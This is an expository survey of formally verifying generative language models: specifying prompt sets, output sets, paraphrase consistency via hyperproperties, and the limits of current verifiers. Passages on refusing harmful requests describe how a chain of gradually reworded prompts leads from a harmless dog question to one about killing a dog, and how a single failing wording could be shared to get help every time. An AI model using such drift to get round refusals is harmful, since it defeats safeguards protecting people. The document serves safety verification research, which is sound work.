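# Defining Semantic Input and Output Sets for Verifying Generative Language Models

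## What must be specified before a text generator can be verified?

Formal verification uses mathematical proof to establish that a system behaves as intended in every possible case, while testing covers only the cases someone has tried. Engineers have verified hardware, software and network protocols for decades, but work on neural networks is much more recent. An early landmark was Reluplex, a 2017 algorithm that proves properties of small networks by solving systems of linear constraints.

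Lawmakers have proposed requiring chatbots to disclose that they are not human when a user asks. Casadio, Dinkar and colleagues (2025) point out in *NLP verification* that users can ask this in a nearly infinite number of ways. No test suite can include them all, but a proof could in principle cover them, which makes verification attractive for language systems. But a proof needs an exact specification of the inputs and the permitted outputs, and nobody has settled how to write one when the output is prose.

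### The verification query

A verification query consists of a network *f*, a set *X* of inputs and a property ψ that the outputs must have. Vorobyov and Ilyushin (2026), in *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism*, write the claim as

∀x ∈ X: ψ(f(x)),

which reads "for every input x in X, the output f(x) has property ψ". The outputs for which ψ is true make up the output set. In practice a verifier looks for the opposite, an input in *X* whose output violates ψ. If it can show that there is none, the user has a worst-case guarantee, one that holds for every member of the input set, and the proved statement is the certificate. If it finds one, the user has a counterexample. It may also run out of time or precision and return "unknown".

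The field grew up on pictures. Take a photograph that a network labels correctly, let every pixel vary by a small amount ε, and try to prove that the label never changes. The input set is a box with one dimension per pixel, and every point in the box is itself a picture. (Text has no such luck, as will appear.)

The box holds infinitely many pictures, so a verifier cannot run the network on each one. Instead, it passes the whole box through the network layer by layer. Vorobyov and Ilyushin give a small example. Let x₁ and x₂ each lie between −1 and 1, and let a layer compute y₁ = x₁ + x₂ and y₂ = x₁ − x₂. Both results lie between −2 and 2. If the next layer adds them, plain interval arithmetic gives a range from −4 to 4. But y₁ + y₂ equals 2x₁, which always lies between −2 and 2. The interval result is sound, meaning that it is certain to contain the true value, but it is twice as wide as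 necessary because interval arithmetic treats y₁ and y₂ as independent when both depend on the same inputs. It therefore cannot prove that the sum stays below 3, even though this is true.

Better methods propagate through the network linear functions of the original inputs instead of intervals, and split the problem into cases when the bounds are still too loose. Splitting can take exponential time in the worst case.

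### "Are you a robot?" as a classification problem

Casadio and colleagues show that the same methods can work on text if the network only has to classify sentences. They use the R-U-A-Robot dataset of 6,800 sentences, some of which ask whether the speaker is talking to a machine. To be cautious, they count ambiguous sentences as asking, which gives 3,400 sentences in the positive class.

One of these is "Can u tell me if you are a chatbot?". The researchers generate six variants of it with simple rules, such as repeating a word or changing the word order, and assume for the moment that the variants keep the meaning. An encoder then turns each of the seven sentences into an embedding, a vector meant to lie close to the vectors of sentences with similar meanings. The smallest and largest values of each of the 30 coordinates define a box around the seven vectors. This box is the embedding region,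 the geometric set that represents the question however the user words it. A convex hull, the smallest convex shape containing the points, would fit better, but the computation it requires grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. The researchers therefore use a box and rotate the data beforehand so that it fits more tightly.

The classifier applied to these vectors has only 30 inputs, 128 hidden units and two outputs, one score for "asks about being a machine" and one for everything else. The output set is every pair of scores in which the first is higher, which is a single inequality that a verifier can work with directly. If the proof succeeds, the classifier gives the positive label to every point in the box, including any that represent sentences nobody has typed yet.

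Verification does not always succeed. After the researchers trained the classifier to resist changes inside such boxes, verifiers could prove at most 45.87% of the boxes for the robot questions and 83.48% for a dataset of medical queries.

A successful proof also covers less than it seems to, because it applies to vectors, while the user cares about sentences. Casadio and colleagues call this mismatch the embedding gap. Most points in a box correspond to no sentence, so a verified box may contain very few sentences. When the researchers drew very small cubes around single sentences, verifiers succeeded on up to 99.60% of them, but such a cube may contain no valid sentence except the one at its centre. Boxes built from reworded sentences did better, containing up to 47.67% of the new rewordings that the researchers generated to test them.

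The gap can also arise when the encoder places a sentence with a different meaning inside the box. The language model Vicuna, asked to rephrase "i really like too chat to a human. are you one?", produced "Do you take pleasure in having a conversation with someone?", which is not a question about identity. If this output's vector falls in the verified box, the certificate guarantees the wrong label for it. The verifier cannot detect this because the proof does not cover the encoder, and nobody can run the encoder backwards to list the sentences that a box contains.

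### What changes when the network writes text

A chatbot's language model takes in a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and returns a probability for each possible next token, so nearly every part of the query above has to change.

A prompt to a text generator is a sequence of vectors, one per token, so its size varies with its length. A box needs a fixed number of coordinates, but "Are you a robot?" and "Am I speaking with a person?" differ in length. Padding the shorter question with blanks would fix the number of coordinates, but the box would then have to span unrelated words that share a position. Word-for-word substitution avoids this problem by keeping the length fixed. Liu, Zhang and Zhao (2026), in *Precise Verification of Transformers through ReLU-Catalyzed Abstraction Refinement*, let the vectors of chosen words move by at most ε. Ladner and Althoff (2026), in *The Misery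 of Mechanistic Interpretability*, draw a convex hull around the synonyms of each token and combine the hulls across positions. Both constructions leave out paraphrases of a different length.

The alternative is to define the prompt set, the inputs that the guarantee covers, as a set of strings. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10⁹⁴ prompts of twenty tokens, too many to check individually. More generally, *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026) explains that a verifier that can only query the model must, in the worst case, try every string in the set, and the number of strings grows exponentially with their length. The set therefore needs some structure that a proof can use, such as a grammar that generates it.

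On the output side, the classifier returned two numbers. A generator defines a probability distribution over all possible answers. Write x for the prompt and y₁, y₂, …, yₙ for the tokens of an answer y, the last of which marks the end of the text. The model produces the answer one token at a time, each conditional on everything before it (hence the name "autoregressive"), so that

p(y | x) = p(y₁ | x) × p(y₂ | x, y₁) × … × p(yₙ | x, y₁, …, yₙ₋₁).

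Suppose the model gives "Yes" a probability of 0.6 as the first token, and then gives the end marker a probability of 0.1. The one-word answer "Yes" so has a probability of 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.06. The remaining 0.54 is spread over longer answers that begin with "Yes", such as "Yes, I am a chatbot" and "Yes, very funny". The probability that an answer falls in an output set Y is the sum of p(y | x) over all strings y in Y.

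The softmax function, which turns a model's scores into probabilities, gives every token a probability above zero. If the system samples from the full distribution, every string is possible, and the claim "the model never answers outside Y" is false unless Y contains every string. The specification must therefore either include the decoding rule, which is the procedure that picks each token, or replace "never" with a threshold. The decoding rule might always pick the most probable token, or draw at random from the few most probable. A threshold might require that the output fall in Y with probability at least 0.999. A classifier that returns the class with the highest score does not need this extra specification.

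The output set Y must also be specified. The classifier already had the label "asks about being a machine" before verification, but generated answers have no labels. "Yes, I'm an AI", "You've reached our automated assistant" and "No human here, I'm afraid" all disclose the same fact, and a list of approved sentences will always miss some. Nor will the same list work for every prompt in the input set. An honest chatbot answers "Yes" to "Are you a robot?" and "No" to "Am I speaking with a person?", even though the classifier correctly puts both questions in one class. The output set must therefore depend on the prompt or consist of something more abstract than strings. Someone must supply an oracle, a fixed procedure that determines whether a text belongs to the set.

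A verifier could treat the next token as the label, since the model computes it in one pass, but requiring that token to stay the same would be strict. When Ladner and Althoff replaced a single content word in a sentence with a synonym, the model's predicted next token changed in 21% of cases. This is a kind of fragility, but the next token doesn't determine the meaning of the full sentence, which may stay the same when the token changes or be reversed when it doesn't.

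Generation also makes it harder for a verifier to propagate bounds, because each step ends in a discrete choice. Within the network, the verifier can compute a range of scores from a box of inputs. The system then picks one token, looks up its vector and feeds it back in. If the score ranges of several tokens overlap, the verifier cannot determine which one the system will pick and must follow each of them separately. With three possible tokens at each of twenty positions, there are about 3.5 billion continuations. The verifier could instead draw one region around the vectors of all the possible tokens, but that region would also contain countless points that don't correspond to any token, and the bounds would get looser with every further step.

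### How large a network verifiers can handle

Even with all of this settled, the model would be too big to verify. Casadio and colleagues say that αβ-CROWN, the leading verifier of the time, could handle convolutional networks (a design mostly used for images) of up to about ten million parameters. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, list a larger network, VGGNet-16, among the test problems. It is an image classifier with 138 million parameters, and some of the queries for it let only a single pixel vary.

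Parameter counts are a poor guide to what can be verified, though, because a network's design matters as much as its size. Language models are transformers, and the competition's transformer benchmark consists of two image classifiers with 68,000 to 76,000 parameters. Their proposers had already reduced the number of layers and attention heads because such networks are hard to verify. Other benchmarks in the competition include larger networks with transformer components, but their input sets have only four or five dimensions.

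Attention, the operation by which a transformer relates tokens to one another, is a large part of the reason transformers are hard to verify. It multiplies two quantities that both vary with the input, and the graph of a product is a saddle, which a flat plane approximates poorly. Let *q* and *k* each lie between −1 and 1. One standard upper bound for their product is the plane q − k + 1, which is exact at q = k = 1 but gives 3 at q = 1 and k = −1, where the true product is −1. Liu and colleagues combine this plane with a mirror-image one that is exact at the second point, and they obtain tighter results on most of 1,400 verification tasks. They tested small sentiment classifiers and TinyBERT, a compact text encoder, and they describe the verification of transformers as still "at a very early stage".

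Memory is also a limit. Vorobyov and Ilyushin needed about 27 gigabytes on one graphics processor to bound a network with a single, very wide hidden layer. Splitting the work across two processors halved that figure but made the bounds far looser in deeper networks. Another of their methods saved less memory but left the bounds unchanged.

The smallest version of GPT-2, a language model from 2019, has 124 million parameters, fewer than VGGNet-16, yet the proofs published in 2026 still cover only pieces of it. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) certifies bounds for attention in its first two layers. Ladner and Althoff bound how far single layers, in GPT-2 and in models of one to two billion parameters, can differ from the simpler networks that researchers use to interpret them. They state that verifiers "do not scale yet to the full model". *Towards Verifiable Transformers* (2026)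 proves a behaviour at GPT-2 scale, the closing of quotation marks, but only for an artefact that the researchers constructed. The original model's own mechanism remains unproved. Today's chatbots are far larger than any of these models.

### Verifying a filter instead of the model

Casadio and colleagues respond by verifying a smaller model. Their classifier for robot questions and its medical counterpart also form the safeNLP benchmark in the competition. In the benchmark's description, they propose using verified models of this kind as filters that screen each prompt before a larger language model receives it. With about 4,000 parameters, such a filter is easily small enough to verify, and the benchmark allows 20 seconds for each of its 1,080 boxes.

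This could work rather well for disclosure. Suppose every prompt that the filter flags bypasses the language model and receives a fixed sentence written by a person. The output set then has one member, no oracle is needed, and the guarantee is complete for every prompt whose vector lies in a verified box. However, the system no longer generates text for the prompts that the guarantee covers. If the operator instead passes flagged prompts to the model with an instruction to be honest, the proof covers only the filter, and the answer is as unverified as before.

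The specification also has a weakness. Every safeNLP query requires the positive label throughout a box, so a filter that flagged every prompt would satisfy all 1,080 queries. Only a filter's test accuracy, which is estimated from samples rather than proved, shows whether it can tell which prompts to flag.

The filter has no effect on the model's replies to the inputs it lets through. For example, a user who asks a travel assistant what it did at the weekend is not asking about its identity. The filter correctly lets the question through, but the proof does not rule out the reply "My husband and I went hiking".

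## How can "the same behaviour however it is worded" be written as a formal property?

Suppose a developer has collected 1,000 wordings of a request for help with forging a passport and wants the model to refuse all of them. If the model samples its words at random, the quantity to specify is r(x), the probability that its answer to prompt x is acceptable (here, a refusal). *BEAVER* (Wadhwa, Suresh and colleagues, 2025) defines the same quantity with an oracle that takes only the answer as input. That is enough here because a refusal is acceptable whichever wording prompted it.

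### Three candidate formulas

An absolute property is one that each prompt's output must satisfy on its own. Its worst-case form is

r(x) ≥ 1 − δ for every x in X,

where X is the prompt set and δ is the failure rate that the developer will tolerate. With δ = 0.01, the model must refuse every wording at least 99% of the time.

A relational property compares the outputs for two or more prompts:

|r(x) − r(x′)| ≤ η for every pair x, x′ in X.

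With η = 0.02, the refusal rates for any two wordings may differ by at most two percentage points. This is the most literal translation of "the same behaviour however it is worded".

A distributional property also needs a probability distribution over the wordings. The developer can then set a minimum for the average of r(x), or for the share of prompts on which r(x) reaches some threshold. In *Lumos*, Chaudhary, Jain and colleagues (2025) give the example that responses to a distribution of harm-eliciting prompts should be safe with probability at least 0.99. They draw prompts at random and use the Clopper–Pearson method to compute a confidence interval for the true probability.

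The table applies these formulas to four imaginary models, with all 1,000 wordings equally likely.

| Model | Lowest r(x) | Largest difference | Average r(x) | Share of prompts with r(x) ≥ 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refuses each wording 99% of the time | 0.99 | 0 | 0.99 | 100% |
| Always refuses 990 wordings, never the other 10 | 0 | 1 | 0.99 | 99% |
| Refuses each wording half the time | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0% |
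| Never refuses | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0% |

A model that never refuses satisfies the relational property perfectly, and so does one that decides whether to refuse by tossing a coin each time. For refusals, the relational property is weaker than the absolute one. If a model meets the absolute property, every r(x) lies between 1 − δ and 1, so no two values can differ by more than δ.

A relational property becomes much more useful once someone has checked a single prompt. If the model refuses one wording 99% of the time and η is 0.02, it must refuse every other wording at least 97% of the time. A developer can also use a relational property when nobody knows the right answer, for example by requiring the same answer to two wordings of an obscure factual question.

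The average is the same for the model that fails rarely on every wording and the one that always fails on ten of them. Users would notice the difference, because anyone who finds one of the ten can get help with the forgery every time and share the wording. An average limits how common bad prompts can be, but not how bad the worst one is. If the average is 0.99, at most 10% of the prompts can have r(x) below 0.9, because the failures of any larger share would be enough to bring the average below 0.99.

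Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Same Question, Different Answers*, found that averages hid failures in this way. They put factual and mathematical questions to 13 models, including GPT-4.1 and the Qwen 3 family, in the original wording and in paraphrases that had passed two automatic checks for equivalent meaning. They used deterministic decoding, so a model could not change its answer by chance. Average accuracy typically moved by only 0 to 5 percentage points, yet models gave conflicting answers within up to 47% of the paraphrase sets. GPT-3.5, for example, averaged 7.1% on one set of short factual questions, compared with 9.1% with the original wording, but its results conflicted within about 40% of the paraphrase sets. Faghih and colleagues therefore also report a strict accuracy, which counts a question as correct only if the model answers every wording correctly, and so checks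 the absolute property on a finite list.

### Why checking answers one at a time cannot establish consistency

Computer scientists encountered relational properties long before language models, mostly in security. *Hyperproperties* (Clarkson and Schneider, 2009) gave a general theory of them. It calls one execution of a system a trace, and a set of permitted traces a trace property. A system has the property if all its traces are in the set, so a checker can examine them one by one. A hyperproperty is instead a set of permitted systems, each represented by the set of all its traces.

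For a language model, a trace can be a prompt together with its answer. No list of permitted traces can capture consistency across wordings. Suppose one model refuses every wording of a request and another complies with every wording. Both are consistent, so the list must contain all the traces of both. A model that refuses some wordings and complies with the rest is inconsistent, but it would also pass, because each of its traces already belongs to one of the consistent models.

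One of Clarkson and Schneider's examples has almost exactly the form that paraphrase consistency needs. Observational determinism is a confidentiality policy for systems that handle both public and secret data. Write T for the set of traces and t[0] for the state in which trace t begins. The policy is

∀t, t′ ∈ T: t[0] =ₗ t′[0] ⟹ t ≈ₗ t′.

The formula requires that if two executions start from states that look the same to a user without clearance, everything that user sees afterwards must also look the same. Otherwise the difference would leak something about the secrets. Replacing "looks the same" with "means the same" gives a formula that requires prompts with the same meaning to receive answers with the same meaning.

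Requirements on averages are also hyperproperties. Clarkson and Schneider's example is a service agreement under which the mean response time over all executions must stay below one second. Whether one slow response is acceptable depends on how fast the others are. Such a requirement is harder to refute than observational determinism, for which two traces are always enough. No finite set of slow responses can refute it, because enough quick ones could still bring the mean below one second. With a fixed list of 1,000 equally likely prompts, a finite number of prompts is enough, but that number may be large. Refuting the claim that the average success rate is at least 99% takes eleven prompts if those prompts always fail, but 501 if every prompt fails 2% of the time.

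### Running two copies side by side

When two traces are always enough to refute a hyperproperty, a verifier can check it by running two copies of the system together, a construction called self-composition. Clarkson and Schneider prove the general case: if some fixed number k of traces is always enough, the hyperproperty holds for a system exactly when a related ordinary property holds for k copies running in parallel.

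For a neural network f, the product network takes a pair of inputs (x, x′) and returns (f(x), f(x′)), with the same weights in both halves. A verifier can treat this as a single network of twice the size. It then checks whether any pair of inputs satisfies the stated relation while the outputs disagree. If no such pair exists, the relational property holds.

Athavale, Bartocci and colleagues (2024), in *Verifying Global Two-Safety Properties in Neural Networks with Confidence*, did this with Marabou, an existing verifier, on networks with up to 50 neurons. Some of their queries concern fairness, which resembles paraphrase consistency because one feature of the input should make no difference. They proved in about ten seconds that an applicant's gender never changes a credit rating that their network gives with more than 50% confidence. For a network that predicts reoffending, the verifier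 took 26 seconds at a confidence threshold of 99% to find two nearly identical defendants of different ethnicity who received different predictions. At 99.9%, it took almost three hours to prove that no such pair exists.

*Verifying Global Neural Network Specifications using Hyperproperties* (2023) notes that the verifiers of 2017 could not handle such queries. They are difficult partly because treating the two copies separately discards what they have in common. Suppose a network computes 3x for x between 0 and 1, and two inputs count as close if they differ by at most 0.1. Each output lies between 0 and 3, so a verifier that bounds the copies separately can only conclude that the difference between the outputs lies between −3 and 3. If it instead tracks the difference between the copies from the inputs onward, it obtains the correct range of −0.3 to 0.3.

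Fukuda, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Branch and Bound for Relational Verification of Neural Networks*, follow this difference for every neuron. They verify what the field calls global robustness,

‖x − x′‖∞ ≤ ε ⟹ |f(x) − f(x′)| ≤ δ,

for all pairs in a box, where the left side means that no coordinate differs by more than ε. (Here δ plays the part of η above.) An earlier tool, RaVeN, settled 115 of their 817 problems. By splitting problems into cases according to which copy of a neuron has the larger value, Fukuda and colleagues settled another 204. That leaves 498 open, on networks with at most 9,518 neurons.

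The first version of the standard language for writing verification queries assumed a single network, so users had to merge two copies into one file, and a solver could not share bounds between them. The second version, *VNN-LIB 2.0* (Roy, Antony and colleagues, 2026), lets the user declare a network twice and mark the second declaration as equal to the first.

Queries about paraphrases are still hard to write in this language. Their conditions compare arithmetic expressions, so "means the same" is harder to write than "differs by at most 0.1 in each coordinate". The two copies must also have inputs of the same shape, which is again a problem for paraphrases of different lengths. For a text generator, one copy would involve much more than a single pass through the network, because computing r(x) requires covering every answer the model might give. The verifier would need this for both prompts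 at once.

### Comparing distributions over meanings

It might seem simpler to sample one answer to each prompt and require the two to agree. Suppose that a model gives an acceptable answer with probability 0.9, and someone asks it the same question twice in the same words. The two verdicts agree with probability

0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82.

The model therefore appears inconsistent 18% of the time even though the prompt has not changed. The agreement rate also cannot show whether wording matters. If one wording always gets an acceptable answer and another gets one 82% of the time, the verdicts again agree 82% of the time, but the difference in r(x) is 0.18 instead of 0.

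Security researchers have encountered the same problem. Macedo and Pacheco (2025), in *Model checking of hyperproperties for high-level relational models*, describe a conference where an editor decides on papers after reading the reviews. A reviewer should learn nothing about papers assigned to other people, so the policy requires two runs with the same visible reviews to end in the same visible decisions. If the editor picks arbitrarily between one reviewer's "accept" and another's "major revision", their tool reports a violation even though no secret has leaked, because the editor can choose differently in the two runs, much as a language model can when it samples.

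The solution is to compare probabilities. Clarkson and Schneider include a policy called probabilistic noninterference, under which each class of executions that look alike to the user without clearance must have the same probability from any two starting states that look alike. For text, the classes would be sets of answers with the same meaning, which researchers commonly form by testing whether answers entail one another. Write P(C | x) for the probability that the answer to prompt x falls in meaning class C. The distance between the behaviour on two prompts is then

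TV(x, x′) = ½ × Σ |P(C | x) − P(C | x′)|,

where the sum runs over all the classes. This is the total variation distance, which is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions with no overlap. *What Did I Do Wrong?* (2024) uses it to compare a model's predictions on inputs that belong to the same class in a labelling task.

The distance depends heavily on the choice of classes. Suppose one wording of a question about Australia's capital always produces "Canberra" and another always produces "It's Canberra." The distance is 1, the largest possible, if every string is its own class, but 0 if strings with the same meaning share a class.

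Comparing only r(x) is too lenient. Suppose one wording gives Canberra with probability 0.6 and Sydney with 0.4, while another gives Canberra with 0.6 and Melbourne with 0.4. Both have r(x) = 0.6, so the relational property holds with η = 0, but the wording clearly affects the answer, and the total variation distance of 0.4 reflects this. Faghih and colleagues also miss such differences in their factual results, because they grade each answer as correct, incorrect or not attempted, so two different wrong answers count as agreement. Total variation is the stricter test, because the distance is never smaller than the difference in r(x), provided the oracle accepts or rejects each meaning class as a whole.

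Ideally, the distance would be zero. *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models* (2026) sets this ideal for confidence estimates (numbers that express how sure a model is of an answer), which should be equal for any two equivalent prompts. But real models don't reach zero even for trivial changes. In *Testing for LLM response differences*, Acharyya, Priebe and Helm (2025) asked Llama 3 8B whether the statistician R. A. Fisher was great, writing "RA" in one prompt and "R.A." in the other. With 168,700 samples for each prompt, the answer was yes 87.0% of the time for one and 94.8% for the other. A standard statistical test rejects equality with near certainty, and with enough samples it would do so for almost any pair of prompts. A relational property with η below about 0.078 fails on this pair.

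Acharyya and colleagues suggest basing the standard on the model's own variation. The user supplies rephrasings that should count as equivalent, and the test estimates the probability of "yes" for each. A new prompt counts as different only if its probability is far from all of these. This works well for deciding whether a new prompt differs by more than the usual noise, but it would make a poor consistency requirement. If the rephrasings gave probabilities spread between 0.1 and 0.9, nearly any new prompt would pass, so the test would be easiest for the most erratic models. The developer has to choose η on other grounds, such as how much harm an inconsistent answer could do.

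### "Close enough in meaning" does not carry over

All of this assumes that someone has already decided which prompts count as equivalent. The usual shortcut is to compare the prompts' embeddings by cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between two vectors, and treat two prompts as equivalent if it exceeds a threshold. This relation is symmetric, and every prompt is similar to itself, but an equivalence relation must also be transitive. Similarity above a threshold is not transitive, because a can be similar enough to b, and b to c, without a being similar enough to c.

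A cosine of 0.95 corresponds to an angle of about 18.2 degrees. After two such steps in the same direction, the angle is 36.4 degrees and the cosine is 0.81. After five, the angle is 91 degrees and the cosine is about −0.02, so the first and last prompts are unrelated by this measure, even though each prompt passed as equivalent to its neighbour. If each step instead turns in a new perpendicular direction, the cosine after five is still 0.95⁵, or about 0.77, but a worst-case guarantee has to cover steps that all go in the same direction.

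Many thresholds in use are looser. *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) examines how rewording the instructions to a language model that grades other models' work affects its verdicts. The verdicts agreed poorly even though the reworded instructions had an average similarity of 0.93, well above the 0.80 threshold that the paper describes as commonly used. At a threshold of 0.80, two steps can lower the cosine to 0.28, and three can make it negative.

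Sentences can drift in the same way:

1. How do I calm a barking dog?
2. How do I quieten a barking dog?
3. How do I silence a barking dog?
4. How do I silence a dog permanently?
5. How do I get rid of a dog permanently?
6. How do I kill a dog?

Many people would accept each question as a rewording of the one before, but a sensible model answers the first and refuses the last. Chaudhary and colleagues use this kind of drift when they specify conversations as paths through a graph of harm-eliciting questions. Edges join questions with similar embeddings, so each turn follows naturally from the one before, but the first and last questions on a path need not be similar.

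This is a serious problem for a relational property. Suppose the property requires any two similar prompts to have refusal rates within η of each other. The refusal rate should rise from about 0 to about 1 over the five steps from the first dog question to the last, so at least one step must raise it by 0.2 or more. If η is below 0.2 and the threshold counts all five steps as similar, the property rules out the model the developer wants. With η = 0.02, the rise would need at least 50 steps. With η = 0, all prompts connected by a chain of similar prompts would need the same refusal rate. Athavale and colleagues make the same point about classifiers, where small steps connect every point in the input space. They write that without an exemption near class boundaries, only "degenerate neural networks" that give every input the same label could pass.

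They require agreement only when the network is confident about at least one of the two inputs. The label can then change along a chain of inputs if the network's confidence drops on the way. Something similar could work for refusals, but it would exempt borderline requests, which are the cases that matter most to a developer who wants firm behaviour on them.

Another option is to compare every prompt with one fixed reference prompt instead of with its neighbours. If every prompt in the set has a cosine similarity of at least 0.95 with the reference, no two prompts can be more than 36.4 degrees apart. If the refusal rate for each prompt is also within η of the reference's, no two rates can differ by more than 2η. Small differences can't accumulate from one prompt to the next, because every prompt is compared with the same reference. However, the guarantee covers only prompts near that reference,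 and sets around different references can overlap. If a prompt is in both a set that the model must refuse and a set that it must answer, no model can satisfy the specification.

Clarkson and Schneider's policy avoids these difficulties because "looks the same to the user" is an equivalence relation. The two ends of a chain of indistinguishable states are also indistinguishable from each other, however long the chain is. A developer can get the same effect by assigning each prompt to a single class and requiring consistency only within classes. Two nearly identical prompts may then fall into different classes and have no constraint between them, so someone has to decide where each class ends.

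## How can a set of prompts with the same meaning be defined?

A developer who sorts prompts into classes must define which prompts each class contains. The definition may leave out prompts that share the meaning, so that the guarantee covers fewer users than it appears to. It may also include prompts with a different meaning, so that the developer demands the wrong behaviour on them and a good model fails verification. The four main ways to define a class all lead to both mistakes.

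### Lists of allowed substitutions

One construction gives each word w a list S(w) of permitted replacements, which includes w itself. The prompt set for a sentence w₁ w₂ … wₙ is then

X = S(w₁) × S(w₂) × … × S(wₙ),

that is, every sentence that takes one word from each list in order. Casadio and colleagues count two papers from 2019 among the first to verify such sets. Jia and colleagues trained small classifiers on film reviews and on pairs of sentences, and used interval arithmetic to bound the effect of every combination of substitutions at once. Huang and colleagues allowed changes to characters as well as words. The approach caught on. Of the sixteen earlier verification methods that Casadio and colleagues tabulate, twelve define the input set by edits to words or characters, and the other four draw a ball around word vectors. None covers paraphrases of whole sentences.

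The sets grow quickly. A ten-word question with four replacements for each word has 5¹⁰ variants, or about 9.8 million. To avoid listing them, a verifier can define a region around each word's vector that contains the vectors of its replacements.

Chen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models That Walk the Talk*, first train the word vectors so that related words lie close together. For each sentence, they then compute δ, the largest distance between any of its words and a permitted replacement, and ε, the furthest that all the word vectors can move while the verifier can still prove that the prediction stays the same. If δ ≤ ε, no combination of replacements changes the prediction. They tested transformers that predict from census data whether someone earns more than $50,000, with gendered words as the replacements. The proof succeeded for all 20 sentences on a network with eight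 transformer blocks, but for only 4 of the 20 on one with ten blocks, although both networks were 88% accurate.

The region also includes words that aren't synonyms. In a second experiment, on detecting toxic comments, the distance δ was 0.0045. The words "gay" and "ass" are 0.0033 apart in that space, so a certificate for a sentence containing one also covers the same sentence with the other substituted. That may be acceptable for a filter that has to flag every word on a blocklist, but the two sentences don't mean the same thing.

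Even a careful list of synonyms can fail, because the construction replaces each word without regard to its neighbours. "Hound" is a fair synonym for "dog", but not in "How long does a hot dog keep in the fridge?" The right list also depends on the task. Casadio and colleagues note that replacing "good" with "best" can change whether one sentence follows from another. Finally, no list allows for prompts with a different length or word order.

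### Counting edits

Edit distance can compare strings of different lengths. It is the smallest number of single-character insertions, deletions and replacements that turn one string into another. The prompt set contains every string within k edits of the original, and a program can check whether a string belongs to it exactly and quickly, without a neural network. With the 95 printable characters of a standard keyboard, 3,119 other strings lie within one edit of "Are you a robot?". Most are typing errors, such as "Are you a robt?".

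The number of edits between two prompts is a poor measure of how much their meanings differ. "Are you a robot?" is four edits away from "Are you a doctor?" but eleven away from "ARE YOU A ROBOT?". A single edit turns "How do I make a bomb?" into "How do I make a comb?", so even the smallest set around the bomb question contains a question that the model should answer. Edit distance is therefore suited to guarantees about typing errors, and only if someone removes the prompts whose meaning has changed.

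A developer could instead specify which edits are allowed. *perturber* (Tran, 2026) catalogues 68 named transformations for testing language models, such as dropping apostrophes, doubling spaces or switching to British spelling. Most are deterministic, so the same text and settings always produce the same output. A prompt set could then contain every prompt that chains of such rules produce. With 50 rules, chains of up to three yield at most 127,550 prompts, few enough to test one by one. The set is reproducible, but it still omits any wording the rules don't generate.

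### Regions around paraphrases

The box that Casadio and colleagues draw around the vectors of reworded questions avoids these limits, because an encoder accepts sentences of any length and word order. Write E for the encoder and R for the region. The prompt set is

X = {x : E(x) ∈ R},

which contains every string whose vector falls in the region, including wordings that nobody has collected.

It is less clear how many such wordings a box contains in practice. For their best network, the verifier proved 21.89% of the boxes for robot questions, and these contained 21.65% of the generated rewordings. For medical queries, it proved 73.47% of the boxes, and these contained 70.6% of the rewordings. Because the two shares are close in both cases, a proved box seems to contain the rewordings of its own question and few rewordings of other questions.

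The shape matters too. Casadio and colleagues also tried zonotopes, which are boxes with slanted sides that can follow the data more closely. With the verifier CORA, this raised the share of medical regions proved from 29.10% to 55.73%. But a tighter fit isn't always an advantage. Many encoders scale every vector to length 1, which places all sentences on the surface of a sphere. A convex hull around points on a sphere touches the surface only at those points, so it would contain the sentences that the developer started with and no others. (Reducing the number of dimensions afterwards, as Casadio and colleagues do, takes the points off the sphere.)

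A more basic obstacle to using such a region for a language model is that their classifier takes a sentence vector as input, while a language model reads one vector per token. Their encoder, all-MiniLM-L6-v2, turns a question of any length into 384 numbers. A language model with token vectors of 4,096 numbers would receive 49,152 numbers for a twelve-token question. Nothing converts the 384 numbers into the 49,152, since the encoder discards information and may give different sentences nearly the same vector.

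One way around this is to find the prompts whose vectors lie in the region. Nobody can run the encoder backwards to list them, so a proof would have to cover the encoder and the language model together, and this encoder is itself a transformer with 22 million parameters.

A verifier cannot pick points from the region and look up their sentences, because almost no point corresponds to a sentence. Dividing each of the 384 coordinates into ten steps gives 10³⁸⁴ cells, and the roughly 10⁹⁴ prompts of twenty tokens can occupy at most one in 10²⁹⁰ of them. For a classifier, a proof over the whole region is still sound despite the empty points, because whatever holds for the region also holds for the sentences in it. But a single misclassified point can make the proof fail, even if no sentence lies near it.

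The remaining option is to train a second network to decode vectors into text. The prompt set then contains the text that this network generates.

### Paraphrasers and decoders

The simplest generative network for defining such a set is a paraphraser, a language model given an instruction such as "Rephrase this sentence 5 times". It assigns a probability q(x′ | x) to every rewording x′ of a prompt x. Because sampling can produce any string, a developer needs a cutoff to limit the set, such as keeping only the strings with q(x′ | x) ≥ τ. Probabilities add up to at most 1, so the set contains at most 1/τ strings, or a million if τ is 10⁻⁶. But such a cutoff favours short prompts. If every token has a probability of 0.5, a τ of 10⁻⁶ excludes every rewording longer than 19 tokens, however faithful.

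A more natural approach is to keep the whole distribution and aim for a distributional guarantee, which a developer can obtain by sampling. The guarantee then depends on how often the paraphraser produces each wording, so rare wordings have little effect on it. The specification also has to fix the exact model, instruction and sampling settings. Tran excludes model-written paraphrases from the catalogue's claim of reproducibility because repeated calls can give different results.

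Paraphrasers also make mistakes that word lists do not. Casadio and colleagues had Vicuna reword medical queries. It reworded a question about getting headaches when not eating enough to mention low blood sugar, a diagnosis the user had not offered. It turned "Hair loss!" into the archaic "Baldness is upon thee!" and rewrote "Where did my period go??" as "I seem to have misplaced my period," taking the question literally.

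A decoder can define a set with a sharp boundary instead of a distribution. Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Learning perturbation sets for robust machine learning*, developed this idea for pictures. They collected pairs consisting of a picture and an altered version of it, for example the same scene in fog or under different lighting. From these they trained a network g that takes a picture x and a list of numbers z and returns an altered picture. The set is

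S(x) = {g(z, x) : ‖z‖ ≤ ε},

the image of a ball under the decoder. Each picture in it corresponds to some z in the ball, so a verifier or an attacker can work with the ball.

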